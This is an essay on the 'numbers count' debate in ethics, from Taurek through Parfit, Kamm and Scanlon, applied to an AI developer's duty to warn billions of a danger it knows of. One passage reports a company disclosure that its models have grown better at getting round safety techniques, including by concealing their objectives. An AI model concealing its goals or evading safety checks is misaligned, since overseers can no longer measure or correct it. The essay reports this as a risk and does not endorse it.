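# Do the numbers count? Dangers to billions and an AI developer's duty to warn

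## What is in dispute when a developer knows of a danger to billions?

Since at least the 1970s, moral philosophers have argued about whether the numbers count, that is, whether a group's greater size is itself a reason to save it rather than a smaller one. Most people think it obviously is, but a minority of philosophers deny it. The dispute matters to anyone who can help a great many people at once, as an AI developer may be able to do when it learns something alarming about a system it has built. The developer seems to have a duty to warn people of a danger it knows about, so that they or others can act on it. If the danger threatens billions, one would expect this duty to be vastly weightier than a duty to warn one person. Whether it is depends on whether and how different people's losses add up.

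### Warning as a kind of rescue

A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, because the child could die, he knows it and can help, and he would only get his trousers wet. A duty to warn rests on the same facts. Someone who notices a rotten plank in a footbridge and then meets a stranger walking towards it must speak up, because the stranger could break his neck and warning him takes one sentence. The warning puts the stranger in a position to save himself. This makes warning easier than most rescues but less certain to work, since it helps only if the hearers can act on it.

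Unlike the passer-by, the developer made the danger. This difference matters in the common law, which generally lets bystanders do nothing but makes an exception for people who create a risk. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Nora Freeman Engstrom describes the American version of the exception, which 32 jurisdictions have adopted. Someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if the conduct was blameless at the time. In one of her examples, a man lends his car to a neighbour on a Friday, believing it is safe. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes felt sluggish. He doesn't tell the neighbour, who crashes on Saturday. The man could be liable for failing to warn the neighbour, even though he did nothing wrong in lending the car.

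The rule applies only when the harm is of a type characteristic of the conduct, so taking a friend to a basketball game does not create a special duty to help if the friend falls down the stairs. Even when the rule applies, reasonable care sometimes means doing nothing. Courts outside Texas and West Virginia seldom cite the rule, so it is better evidence of a widely shared moral judgment than of how judges usually decide cases.

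The moral argument does not depend on the law. The passer-by's reasons for helping the child in the pond do not depend on who put the child there, so whatever requires a bystander to warn requires the developer to warn too. Having created the danger can only add to that duty, unless it also supplies an excuse. The likeliest excuse is that a developer that speaks up may lose sales, its lead over competitors, or a lawsuit, where a bystander would lose a minute. But the developer faces these losses mostly because it made the dangerous thing, and embarrassment would hardly excuse the man with the bad brakes from making the phone call. So the developer owes at least what a bystander owes, and probably more than a warning, since it can often repair or shut down what it has built. It also owes this to a great many people. American law already requires a company to take reasonable care towards everyone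 whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

### What developers knew in 2026

All this applies only if the developer knows something the public does not. In 2026 the leading developers clearly did, though what they knew was much less definite than a probability that everyone will die.

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. The night before, it had concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. It said it was publishing to be transparent with the public and the security community. By 1 September, the date of *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had named Astra its first model at the Critical level. With the right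 tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

This is knowledge of a capability, and OpenAI judged in the same post that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Still, the operators of those well-protected systems had an obvious interest in knowing about the capability. The post also includes a small, ordinary example of the duty to warn. During testing, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws in other people's software, and OpenAI began telling the maintainers. Announcing an unrepaired flaw publicly would also help attackers, so the duty to warn sometimes means telling the few people who can fix the problem first and everyone else later.

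Anthropic put its starkest warning in a prospectus for investors, which became public on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the worry. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the warning applies above all if people misuse or weaponise such systems or let them run with a high degree of autonomy. Securities law requires companies to list whatever might hurt shareholders, and lawyers tend to list generously, so the passage alone is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects to happen. The company's admission about the limits of its own knowledge is more telling, because a developer knows how much it can no longer check and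 outsiders may not. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline as a result.

The latest report is also the hardest to assess. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The sources disagree about whether the problem is fixable. OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If that is right, the duty to warn applies before a model is released.

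The public has been warned in general terms that AI may be very dangerous, but it mostly doesn't know which model is dangerous, how capable it is, or how well it is contained. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes safety practices so opaque that verifying them is largely left to the companies themselves and evaluators they hire. Disclosure can also help a developer's competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published internal figures on how well the company's models predict text. He conceded that they would show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Disclosure carries a legal risk too. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when companies acknowledge possible misuse of their systems, they make it easier to argue in court that the misuse was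 foreseeable. A developer that knows of a danger therefore has real reasons to keep quiet, and it matters how much weight the people in danger carry against those reasons.

### Claims, and whether they add up

Suppose a pharmacist discovers that two batches of tablets have left her shop with the wrong labels. One went to a single customer, who will die if he takes his evening dose. The other went to forty customers, who will each get a bad headache. She has time to trace and ring the buyers of only one batch.

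Each customer has a claim on the pharmacist, which is what they can demand on their own behalf, and it is as strong as what they stand to lose. The single customer's claim is very strong, and the other forty have weak ones. If the pharmacist uses pairwise comparison, she compares one person's claim with one other person's and never weighs group against group. She then rings the man, because nobody on the longer list stands to lose anything like a life. If she accepts aggregation, she adds the claims of different people into a total that can outweigh another claim. She will presumably still ring the man, since forty headaches come nowhere near a death, but her decision now depends on the total, and with a long enough list that total might outweigh his claim.

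If the second batch is deadly too, one life is at stake against forty. Every claim is then equally strong, so pairwise comparison alone doesn't settle whom she should ring. Most people are still confident that she must ring the forty. Numbers sceptics deny that the group's greater size obliges her to do so. John Taurek, the best-known of them, would have let her toss a coin.

The pharmacist has to choose whom to ring, but a developer can reach everybody with one public warning. Nobody in danger goes without help because somebody else got it, so there is no need to toss a coin to decide whom to help, and a numbers sceptic can favour the warning as readily as anyone. The reasons against warning are the developer's own losses, the longer wait for users who would get something useful, and the fear a false alarm would cause. If adding up matters to the developer's case, it matters because of these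 burdens.

The dispute is between two theses about the developer's duty to warn. According to the overwhelming-duty thesis, the claims of billions combine into a duty so strong that hardly any burden could excuse silence and hardly any competing consideration could outweigh it. According to the same-in-kind thesis, the developer owes the warning to each person separately, because of what that person stands to lose, so the duty is the same in kind as it would be if only one person were in danger.

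The reasoning behind the same-in-kind thesis is easiest to see by contrast with insurance. Anthropic also told investors, as Nolan reports, that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Losses add up for insurers because the insurers pay all of them. But if eight billion people die, each of them loses one life, and no one suffers the combined loss. The natural reply is that a loss can be larger even if no one person suffers all of it, and much of the literature is about whether that reply begs the question.

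The two theses are less opposed than they sound. A duty that is the same in kind as a duty to one person need not be slight, because a person who may be about to die can already demand a lot from someone who could warn her. The duty could also vary in degree. Someone could hold that the developer owes the warning to each person separately and that it must accept a greater burden as the number of people rises. To see where the two sides disagree, we have to ask what the numbers are supposed to change.

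### What the numbers might change

The number of people in danger might affect whether there is a duty to warn at all. It does not in the pharmacist's case, because she must ring about deadly tablets even if only one customer has them. The number could matter in this way only where no single person has enough at stake to create the duty, as when every customer faces a tiny chance of a mild rash and tracing them would take her all week.

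The numbers might instead change the duty's stringency, which is how much sacrifice it can require and how much it takes to override it. The pharmacist must surely miss her train to save one customer. Suppose she can reach forty only by going on local radio, which would ruin her business. If the customers' claims add up, the sacrifice she must be ready to make grows with the number of customers. If they do not, she must make whatever sacrifice the strongest single claim can require, and thirty-nine more claims of the same strength do not increase it. The word "overwhelming" describes the duty's stringency, and this is where the two theses really conflict.

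Finally, the numbers might change how wrong it is to breach the duty. If the pharmacist rings nobody and forty people die, she has surely done worse than if one had died. Even a numbers sceptic can agree up to a point, since she has wronged forty people instead of one. But the sceptic will resist the claim that these forty wrongs add up to a single wrong forty times as grave. A breach can also be graver without the duty being more stringent. A judge might punish forty deaths more severely than one without thinking that the pharmacist was required to sacrifice more to prevent them.

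These questions are easy to confuse when billions of people are in danger. Even if a developer's silence before a catastrophe would be among the worst wrongs anyone has ever done, it follows that the developer must make any sacrifice to avoid it only if the stringency of a duty rises with the gravity of a breach. That assumption may well be true, but it needs an argument.

### Two invented cases

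Both examples below are invented, with probabilities chosen for clarity rather than measured.

A developer has built a system that may kill all eight billion people alive, and only the developer knows of the danger. The risk is shared, meaning that it strikes either everyone exposed or no one. The developer can publish a warning, and governments, other companies and the public would act on it.

- In Case A, the warning cuts the risk of death from 1% to 0.5%.
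- In Case B, the warning cuts it from one in a million to half of that, one in two million.

Real developers have no figures as precise as these, but Case A is not exaggerated compared with what some of them say. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. His estimate is a personal judgment about AI in general, and it does not show that any one announcement could halve the risk. Case B represents the remote dangers that a careful company might discover and be tempted not to act on.

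In both cases the same eight billion people are at risk of being killed, and the warning halves that risk. The cases differ in how much the warning helps each person. In Case A it lowers her chance of being killed by half a percentage point, enough that people would expect to be told. In Case B it lowers that chance by one in two million, and few people would change their plans for the day over that. Across eight billion people, though, the reduction in Case B saves 4,000 lives in expectation.

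Neither case specifies how much the developer would lose by giving the warning, and much depends on this. If it would lose nothing, even one person's faint claim in Case B might be enough to require a warning. Suppose instead that warning would delay the developer by a year and lose it most of its lead. In Case A, it is still reasonable to ask whether a single person's claim is strong enough to require that sacrifice. In Case B, what any one person stands to gain seems far too little to justify it. If the developer must still warn in Case B, the duty seems to depend on the number of people in danger. A numbers sceptic then has to explain how the duty could arise without appeal to that number, or accept that the developer may keep quiet.

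## Why did John Taurek deny that the numbers count?

How much that choice should trouble a numbers sceptic depends on the sceptic's reasons. The arguments that philosophers still debate come from a single paper, *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek 1977). Taurek took a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot in which someone owns a small supply of a life-saving drug. Six people will die without it. One of them, whom Taurek calls David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth of it each.

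Most people think the owner should save the five unless she has a special reason not to, such as a promise to David or that he is likely to end a war soon. Taurek thought that even without such a reason she had no duty to save the five, and would have none if there were fifty. He knew this sounded odd, so he tried to show that people who would save the five have other, firmer convictions that they cannot reconcile with that choice.

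### What David and his friend may do

In one version of Taurek's case, David owns the drug. Hardly anyone would say that he must give it away and die so that five strangers can live. Taurek imagines someone urging David to do so because five deaths are far worse than one, and David answering, "Worse for whom?" It is far worse for David if he dies. He also doesn't wrong the others by taking his own medicine. None of them has a claim on it, so in Taurek's view the five together have none either, and they would be murderers if they killed him by taking it.

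Suppose that the drug belongs to someone who knows David and likes him. Taurek saw no reason why she may not give it to David, since David would have been allowed to use it himself if it were his. He generalized that if B may protect himself from a loss instead of protecting C from one, then a third party with no special obligations may also protect B instead of C. So nobody without special obligations has to save the five, since they may save David instead.

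This principle led Taurek to deny that a bystander who can save either B's arm or C's life must save the life. His denial is hard to accept. Many of us think that B may keep his arm even if C will die as a result, but surely the bystander must save C. Taurek suspected that many people who disagree with him half believe that B himself ought to give up the arm, and go easy on B only because they doubt they could do it themselves. He added that he would not expect anyone to lose an arm to save his life. Parfit (1978) made Taurek's denial the starting point of his reply, *Innumerate Ethics*.

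The argument also depends heavily on David owning the drug. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, imagines that the six fall ill in the wilderness and find a first-aid kit that belongs to none of them. It no longer sounds outrageous to remind David that there are five others, and he might well think it selfish to insist that his life weigh as much as all of theirs. If so, the original request was outrageous because the drug was David's. That would show only that rights can outweigh numbers, which is compatible with numbers counting.

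Taurek's other argument about the friend does not rely on what David may do. Many people who would save five strangers rather than one would still allow the owner to save David because she likes him. But liking David does not make his death a worse event, and it does not oblige her to save him, as a promise would. If she had signed a contract to deliver the drug to the five, her preference for David would hardly justify withholding it. A duty that mere liking can override must be feeble, so Taurek concluded that either she would be wrong to save David or nobody has a duty to save the five.

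The class notes *Do Numbers Count?* (2021) contain a parallel to Taurek's argument. Someone who can safely pull a stranger from a burning car must do it, but if his son is also in the car and he can save only one of them, he may choose his son. By Taurek's reasoning, he would have had no duty to save the stranger even if the stranger were alone, which can't be right. The notes leave open whether the parallel works, and Taurek could reply that a father has obligations to his son. But most of us would say the same about a neighbour the rescuer happened to like. The duty to the stranger gives way because another person's life is at stake, and the rescuer's liking for the neighbour only determines which of them he saves.

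That doesn't quite refute Taurek's argument, because in the drug case the owner's liking for David has to make up for four more deaths. Lawlor answers more simply that the owner may be free to save David even though saving the five would be better, and if saving them would be better, the numbers count.

### Worse for whom?

Most of Taurek's case rests on David's question. Taurek refused to call an outcome worse without saying for whom, or for what purpose, whereas anyone who says the owner must save the five presumably thinks that five deaths are worse than one. It is worse for each of the five if David gets the drug and worse for David if they do, while an owner who knows none of them loses nothing either way.

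Taurek rejected the obvious objection that five deaths are simply worse than one, whether or not they are worse for anyone in particular. He said he could give no satisfactory account of what "simply worse" means, but he thought that calling an outcome simply worse at least implies that one ought to prefer the alternative, and that failing to prefer it is a moral shortcoming. David prefers the outcome in which he lives and the five die. Taurek found nothing wrong with that preference, so he would not call that outcome simply worse.

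Lawlor replies that we excuse David because morality would ask too much if it required him to prefer his own death. A better test is someone with nothing at stake. If the owner has never met any of the six and still hopes that the five die and David lives, something does seem wrong with her. Taurek could call her preference arbitrary, but on his account of "worse" he would have to say the same if she hoped that the five would live, and few people would find that hope arbitrary.

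### Headaches and statues

Taurek's remaining argument is about suffering. Suppose you could spare a stranger a mild pain by accepting a considerably worse one. He would have no business asking you to. If many more strangers faced a mild pain too, none of them could give you a better reason than he could, and Taurek thought it contemptible for any of them to appeal to the awful total. However many people have minor headaches, none of them has a migraine. On this view, you should compare your own pain with that of any one of them, which is called pairwise comparison.

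He then treated deaths in the same way. None of the five loses any more because the other four die too.

This last claim is plainly true, but what follows from it is less clear. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers scepticism, equal chances, and pluralism*, imagine someone who has made equally important promises to six people, one to each, and can now keep either five of them or only the sixth. Keeping the five seems reasonable, and it would be strange to object that no single person had received five promises. Similarly, the owner of the drug can care how many people survive without believing in some larger being who survives five times over.

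The headaches are also the easier case for Taurek. Someone can agree that no number of headaches outweighs a migraine, because each headache is so much milder, and still think that five deaths outweigh one.

Taurek suspected that people who count lives think of human beings as they think of valuable objects. If a fire threatened six objects that he valued equally, five in one room and one in another, he would rescue the five, because together they were worth five times as much to him. People did not matter to him in that way. As mere objects, he wrote, they would be "nearly as common as toadstools". He cared about the loss to the person, not the loss of the person. If Michelangelo's *Pietà* lost an arm, the loss would matter only to people who value the statue. If a person lost an arm, Taurek would mind because that person would miss it.

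### Why he would toss a coin

If the owner cares equally about all six, and each would lose the same thing, Taurek saw no reason for her to favour either side. He would toss a coin to decide whether David or the five get the drug, so that each of the six has a 50% chance of getting it. He thought this the best way to express equal concern for each of them, and suggested that no one could complain.

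Lang and Lawlor point out that Taurek says only that he would flip a coin, not that everyone must. Some of his followers do think everyone must, while others think the drug's owner may choose whom to save without flipping one. *Save the Five*, a recent reply to Taurek, distinguishes the two camps.

The coin toss raises a problem of its own. In another of Lang and Lawlor's cases, Catherine sits on one rock, Jules and Jim sit on another, and there is time to reach only one. Jules would rather have a 50% chance than none, but he would much rather be certain of rescue, as he would be if the rescuer went by numbers. If he complains, the rescuer has to tell him that Catherine's chance is the same as his. The rescuer is then comparing people from a standpoint that belongs to none of them. Taurek distrusted that standpoint when others used it to say that five deaths are worse than one. He can correctly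 reply that comparing chances is different from adding losses, but he can no longer dismiss the larger number merely because no one sees it from their own point of view.

Taurek did allow for one kind of case in which numbers can affect what a rescuer should do. In his example, a volcano threatens an island with a crowd at the north end and a handful of people at the south, and a Coast Guard captain has the only ship. Taurek accepted that the captain may well have a duty to go north rather than toss a coin, because the ship is not the captain's own. If the islanders have equal claims on it, and none of them knew in advance where an eruption would catch him, they could all have agreed to a rule of saving the larger group, since it gives each of them the best chance. The captain would then owe it to them to follow the rule. This argument does not require adding up deaths. The argument fails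 if the same few people always live in the south, since they can see from the start that the rule does less for them.

This may concede more than Taurek realised. *Save the Five* describes a case in which the roll of a die determines which one of six strangers will go to a small island, while the other five go to a bigger one. The rescuer hasn't seen the roll. Sending her ship to the bigger island gives each stranger a five-in-six chance of rescue instead of one in six. If she could raise one person's chance that much without affecting anyone else, she obviously should, and choosing the bigger island amounts to doing this six times.

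A stubborn sceptic could refuse to combine the six improvements. If he accepts the result, he has to say what the rescuer could learn about the strangers that would free her from having to go to the bigger island. Learning that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order would hardly be enough. Perhaps knowing all six people intimately would be, but then Taurek's view would no longer cover strangers, as he meant it to.

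### Ten billion people and one astronaut

In *Why the Numbers Should Sometimes Count* (1988), Sanders raised the number of lives at stake from fifty to ten billion. A pilot has lost control of a spaceship full of explosives, which is heading for a planet of ten billion people. She can eject and will be safe whatever happens. Before she ejects, she can fire a small rocket once, which would turn the ship away from the planet and into a capsule carrying one astronaut. The planet's people have chosen to have no dealings with anyone outside their system. Sanders included this detail to rule out special reasons for saving them, but Taurek suggested in conversation that putting each of the ten billion victims on a separate planet would do this more neatly.

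Most people would say the pilot should fire the rocket, even though this would send the ship at someone who had been in no danger. On Taurek's view, she should toss a coin.

Sanders granted Taurek nearly everything. He agreed that losses to different people do not sum, and that losing the planet would be no greater loss to anyone than losing the capsule, though more people would suffer an equal loss. But if the losses to people give the pilot no reason to prefer either outcome, she can look for a reason elsewhere, and the obvious one is that far more people would be gone if the planet were lost. People are worth saving because they are people, so she can count the loss of people without adding up the losses to them.

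He also suspected that Taurek himself relied on the loss of persons. David stands to lose no more than any of the others, so a friend is presumably permitted to prefer saving him because she values him more, which is a fact about what she would lose if he died.

Sanders reports Taurek's reply from a discussion of the paper in California in the summer of 1980. Taurek said that the friend feels David's loss more keenly because she aches with him, not because she values him as she might value a painting. He also denied that equal losses leave the pilot free to decide on other grounds. He held that the losses are what matters most in the case, and that because they are equal they call for a fair procedure. Tossing a coin is therefore not a sign of indifference. Taurek thought that going by the numbers made the same kind of mistake as saving someone because he is wearing a red sweater and red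 is your favourite colour.

Sanders found this coherent but very demanding. Someone can care equally about each person's loss and also think the world is better for having people in it. Taurek has to rule out this second thought altogether, and Sanders could find no argument in Taurek's paper for doing so. He slightly overstated the point when he said that Taurek must condemn anyone who saves the five for this reason, since the paper denies only that they have to save them. But even this weaker claim is true only if the value of the extra people counts for nothing, or for too little to create a duty, which is very hard to believe when there are ten billion people on one side.

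Sanders admitted that the dispute came down to competing intuitions, and he offered a compromise to readers who still favored flipping a coin. Perhaps equal concern prevails when the choice is between one life and five, and numbers become decisive somewhere above that. Lawlor, who holds a similar view, notes that people see a real dilemma in choosing between one person and two, but none in choosing between one and a million. On Taurek's view, both choices should be equally easy. Lawlor concludes that giving everyone a chance has some value, which a large enough difference in numbers can outweigh. This seems the best view of the coin flip, though it means giving up Taurek's main claim.

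If Sanders's reply is right, the developer has an enormous reason to warn billions of people, and that reason doesn't depend on adding up their individual losses. But the reply is a problem for anyone who thinks the developer owes those people a warning. The value of there being people in the world is not any one person's claim, so nobody can demand a warning on her own behalf by appealing to it.

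### What Taurek did not deny

Taurek set aside the option of helping nobody, and in a footnote declined to say whether it would be wrong, so he did not excuse the rescuer who stays at home. As *Save the Five* observes, his paper is strictly compatible with there being no duties of rescue at all, but in that case few of his arguments would have much point. The teaching notes *Taurek's Three Arguments* present his thesis as one about benevolence. A benevolent person will certainly save someone, and Taurek denied only that her benevolence must lead her to save the larger group.

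Taurek's thesis is about choosing between separate groups when a rescuer cannot help both. If B will die whatever the rescuer does but she can still save C, Lawlor thinks Taurek would tell her to save C, because that is better for C and worse for nobody. The same reasoning applies to a public warning, which doesn't have to leave anyone out.

The case is different if the developer must make a great sacrifice to give the warning. Taurek thought that nobody is obliged to lose an arm to save another person's life, and that if no individual in a group can give you a good enough reason to make a sacrifice, the group can't either. Together, these claims imply that you may keep your arm even if ten billion people will die as a result. He made an exception for special obligations, and a developer that created the danger probably has one. But on his view, an innocent bystander could keep quiet to save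 her arm, however many people were in danger.

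## How do Parfit and Kamm answer Taurek?

Derek Parfit replied to Taurek within a year. He began with Taurek's argument that if B may keep his arm even though C will die, a bystander may save B's arm instead of C's life. Parfit was willing to suppose that B may keep his arm, but he denied that the bystander has the same permission.

### Whose arm it is

An agent-relative permission lets someone give extra weight to their own interests, and it does not pass to a third party. In Parfit's view, B may save his own arm instead of rescuing C. A bystander cannot appeal to that permission because the arm is not hers. She loses nothing by rescuing C, so she must do it. Similarly, David may take his medicine and let the five die because the life he saves is his own, but a stranger who owns the drug cannot give that reason for saving David.

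Taurek accepted that parents ought to put their own children first, and nobody infers from this that strangers ought to put those children first too. He never considered whether permissions might also fail to transfer to strangers. His only support for extending B's permission to a third party was that she may surely take the same interest in B's welfare as B does. Parfit replied that this is ambiguous. If it means that she may care about B as much as B does, then B is someone she loves, and the case is no longer about strangers. If it means that she may give B's welfare the same priority as B may give it, it restates what Taurek had to prove.

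Parfit also pointed out how unusual Taurek's position is. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, agree that your duty to help cannot depend on whether the loss would be yours, but they conclude that B should give up his arm. Taurek instead let B keep it and extended the permission to everyone. It follows that a nurse with one painkiller may give it to a patient with a mild ache rather than to one in agony, and Parfit could think of nobody else who believed this.

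Parfit's answer is slightly different when the drug's owner is David's friend. If she merely prefers David, Parfit thought we should say that she must save the five. If she loves him, his death would be a terrible loss to her, and a duty to strangers can give way to that without being weak. A contract or a soldier's duty might still bind her, but these are special obligations, and duties to strangers need not be as strict.

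This shows only that what David and his friend may do is poor evidence of what everyone else may do, not that numbers count. It also leaves the innocent bystander free to keep quiet about a danger to save her own arm. But a journalist who learned of the danger would not be free to keep quiet to spare the developer a loss, because the loss would not be hers.

### Fifty headaches

To show that numbers count, Parfit had to defend adding up losses, which Taurek claimed not to understand. Parfit started with someone who might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more in all. The comparison is rough, but it makes sense. If fifty people instead have one headache each, and each headache is about as bad as before, together they involve about as much suffering. "More suffering" means the same thing in both cases, so anyone who understands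 it within one life understands it across several.

The claim was that fifty people's headaches might together be as bad as a migraine. Taurek was right that they do not give anyone a migraine, but nobody had said they did. Parfit found a similar mistake in C. S. Lewis, who argued that when two people have toothache nobody suffers twice the pain, and concluded that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain. Parfit asked why Lewis, who required a sum of suffering to be felt by one person, did not also require it to be felt at one time. By that standard, a long illness would be no worse than its worst moment.

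Sanders objected that headaches have a cumulative effect when one person has them all, but not when they are spread across many people. A person having a fiftieth headache has been worn down by the earlier ones. Parfit partly allowed for this by granting that pains in separate lives may each be easier to bear. He thought that enough of them would still involve more suffering, and this seems right. The cumulative effect changes how many people's headaches it takes to match one person's fifty. To show that headaches in different lives can't be added at all, Sanders would need the cumulative effect to be the only reason fifty headaches are worse than one. But fifty would be worse than one even for somebody who forgot each headache by the next morning.

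Taurek could accept that there is more pain when more people are in pain and still deny that this is morally worse. Many people think we should spare one person agony rather than spare any number of others a minor pain, and Taurek could say that his view explains why. Parfit considered the rival explanation that we favour whoever would be worst off. He imagined that many people spent yesterday in agony while one person had a minor pain. Today the one faces agony and the many face minor pain. If we help the many, the one will have had a day of agony and a day of minor pain, and so will each of the many if we help him instead. Whoever ends up worst off would be equally badly off either way, so anyone who would still help him needs another explanation.

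Parfit suggested that the urgency of a person's claim may not match the badness of the outcome. Someone who accepts this can help one man in agony before a million people with headaches, agree that the million people's pain is worse than his, and still save a million lives rather than one. Doubting that headaches should take priority over agony therefore doesn't commit anyone to Taurek's view about deaths.

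### Each counts for one

Taurek also argued from fairness. If David and the five all pay for a rescue service, it seems unfair to charge David for one that would always save the five first, so Taurek suggested tossing a coin. Parfit replied with a case in which David would lose only his umbrella, not his life. It would still be unfair to charge him for a service that never helped him, but nobody would toss a coin between five lives and an umbrella. Parfit proposed that the five pay David's share instead.

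Where nobody has paid, Parfit agreed that there is some reason to give people equal chances. A rescuer who can save only one of two strangers loses nothing by tossing a coin. But when the choice is between one person and five, he thought the loss from tossing a coin outweighs the gain in fairness. David's death would be bad luck, and the toss could only shift that bad luck to others.

Parfit's last argument was that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." But Taurek had also appealed to equal concern to support his own view. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equality doesn't favour either view.

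Muñoz compares Parfit's and Taurek's views to voting rules. If each person in danger votes for their own rescue, Parfit's view works like majority rule, and Taurek's works like a unanimity rule, under which no group, however large, can outvote a single opponent. Under both rules it makes no difference which voter casts which vote, so neither gives anyone special power. But one extra vote always breaks a tie under majority rule, and it may not under unanimity. Muñoz argues that this is a difference in how each person counts, since many rules that treat voters as equals, such as a two-thirds rule, leave some ties unbroken when a vote is added.

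The comparison makes Taurek's view look a little better than it is. A voter with a veto can usually block what she fears, whereas David's veto only stops the rescuer from being obliged to save the five. She may still save them and let him die. But Muñoz is right that Parfit's slogan doesn't prove Parfit's conclusion. Muñoz also conjectures that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count, although he finds Taurek's view close to incredible. That would limit what anyone can prove to Taurek, but it need not trouble people who reject his starting points.

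### Putting one death in place of another

Frances Kamm, a philosopher who rejects utilitarianism but thinks numbers count, has two well-known arguments against Taurek. Both try to justify saving the larger group without adding up people's losses. A case from *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) illustrates both arguments. Alan needs all of a medicine to survive, while Bob and Christine need only half of it each.

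1. It is worse if Bob and Christine both die than if only Bob dies, because it is worse for Christine and better for nobody in their group.
2. Alan's death would be as bad as Bob's.
3. If two outcomes are equally bad, whatever is worse than one is worse than the other.
4. So it is worse if Bob and Christine die than if Alan dies.

Taurek could accept the first step, since the outcome is worse for someone in particular. Muñoz thinks he should question what "as bad as" means. A ten-dollar bill is worth exactly as much as two fives, and you can swap them without loss. A career in the arts and a career in journalism may be equally good in a looser sense that philosophers call parity, where neither is better but they are good in different ways. A slightly higher salary would make journalism better than before, but it might still be no better than the arts. Alan's death and Bob's may also be on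 a par. Adding Christine's death to Bob's makes things worse than Bob's death alone, but perhaps not worse than Alan's.

Muñoz notes that Kamm and Parfit both accept something like parity between different people's lives, so Taurek isn't inventing it to defend his view. But two options are no longer on a par when the difference between them is big enough. Saving one person's finger is on a par with saving another's, but saving a third person's life is better than either. Taurek has to say that no number of additional deaths makes a big enough difference, which is much harder to believe of ten billion deaths than of two.

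Taurek also has to give up the rule that if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Muñoz 2022) gives the case of a rescuer who can save Aaron alone, Aaron and Alex together, or Betty. On Taurek's view, saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving Aaron and Alex. Yet saving Aaron alone is worse than saving both Aaron and Alex.

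Weyma Lübbe tried to defend Taurek by ranking the needless waste of Alex's life below saving Betty. Muñoz replies with a drug that can save either a hundred people or Betty. Lübbe would have to say that saving ninety-nine of the hundred is worse than saving only Betty, because one of the hundred dies needlessly, even though two people die in the first case and a hundred in the second. Muñoz also constructs a case in which all three options waste a life, so Lübbe cannot rank just one of them lower. He concludes that Taurek must give up the rule, but can do so coherently if each person's survival is a separate dimension of value.

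Even if Kamm's argument succeeds, it shows that eight billion deaths are worse than one but not how much worse. So it cannot by itself establish that a duty to warn grows in proportion to the number of people in danger.

### Balancing one life against one

Kamm's other argument uses pairwise comparison, the method that seemed to leave the pharmacist with a tie when both batches were deadly.

1. If only Alan needs the medicine, the rescuer must save him.
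2. If Bob needs it too and she can save only one of them, his claim balances Alan's, and she may save either.
3. If she can save Christine along with Bob, Christine's claim must also be able to affect the choice, because her life matters as much as theirs.
4. Nobody on Alan's side balances Christine, so her claim decides the matter, and the rescuer must save Bob and Christine.

T. M. Scanlon adopted this argument as a tie-breaker in his contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles no one could reasonably reject. Contractualists consider objections to a principle one person at a time, so Scanlon could not say that two people's objections outweigh one's. But he thought Christine could reject Taurek's principle on her own behalf, because it lets the rescuer decide as if Christine weren't there.

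Doggett denies this. On Taurek's view, Christine's presence means that the rescuer may save her, and must save her if Bob is saved. The same is true of some people on Kamm's view. Suppose Bob and Christine are on an island and Diane joins them. The rescuer was already going there, so Diane affects who gets into the boat but not where it goes. If that is enough to take Diane's life seriously, Taurek can say that he takes Christine's seriously too.

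The tie-breaker's defenders can reply that Christine's case is different because there was a tie before she arrived. But this reply assumes that an extra person must break a tie, which Taurek denies. As Muñoz says, that principle doesn't follow from treating people as equals. The principle is still very plausible, and someone who accepts it on its own merits has a good reason to save Bob and Christine.

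### Does the tie-breaker combine claims?

Michael Otsuka raised a different problem in his reply to Scanlon, *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (Otsuka, 2000). If Bob were not in danger, Christine's claim would only equal Alan's, and the rescuer could save either. Christine's claim therefore defeats Alan's only when Bob's is added. Otsuka concluded that the argument relies on the combined claims of Bob and Christine, which Scanlon's contractualism rules out.

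Some defenders reply that Alan's and Bob's claims cancel each other out, leaving only Christine's. Doggett finds this very odd, because if balanced claims disappeared, there would be no reason to save anyone when only Alan and Bob were in danger. To avoid this, defenders have to say that the claims disappear only when Christine is in danger too, but her being in danger can hardly remove the reason to save Bob.

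If the claims of Bob and Christine do combine, Kamm needs a reason why smaller claims don't. Otherwise, being able to save a finger along with Bob might determine whether the rescuer saves Bob or Alan. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, returned to Otsuka's criticism and examined what balancing and tie-breaking involve in different cases. She does not let very small claims decide who lives, and Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, defend a version of this restriction on grounds of fairness.

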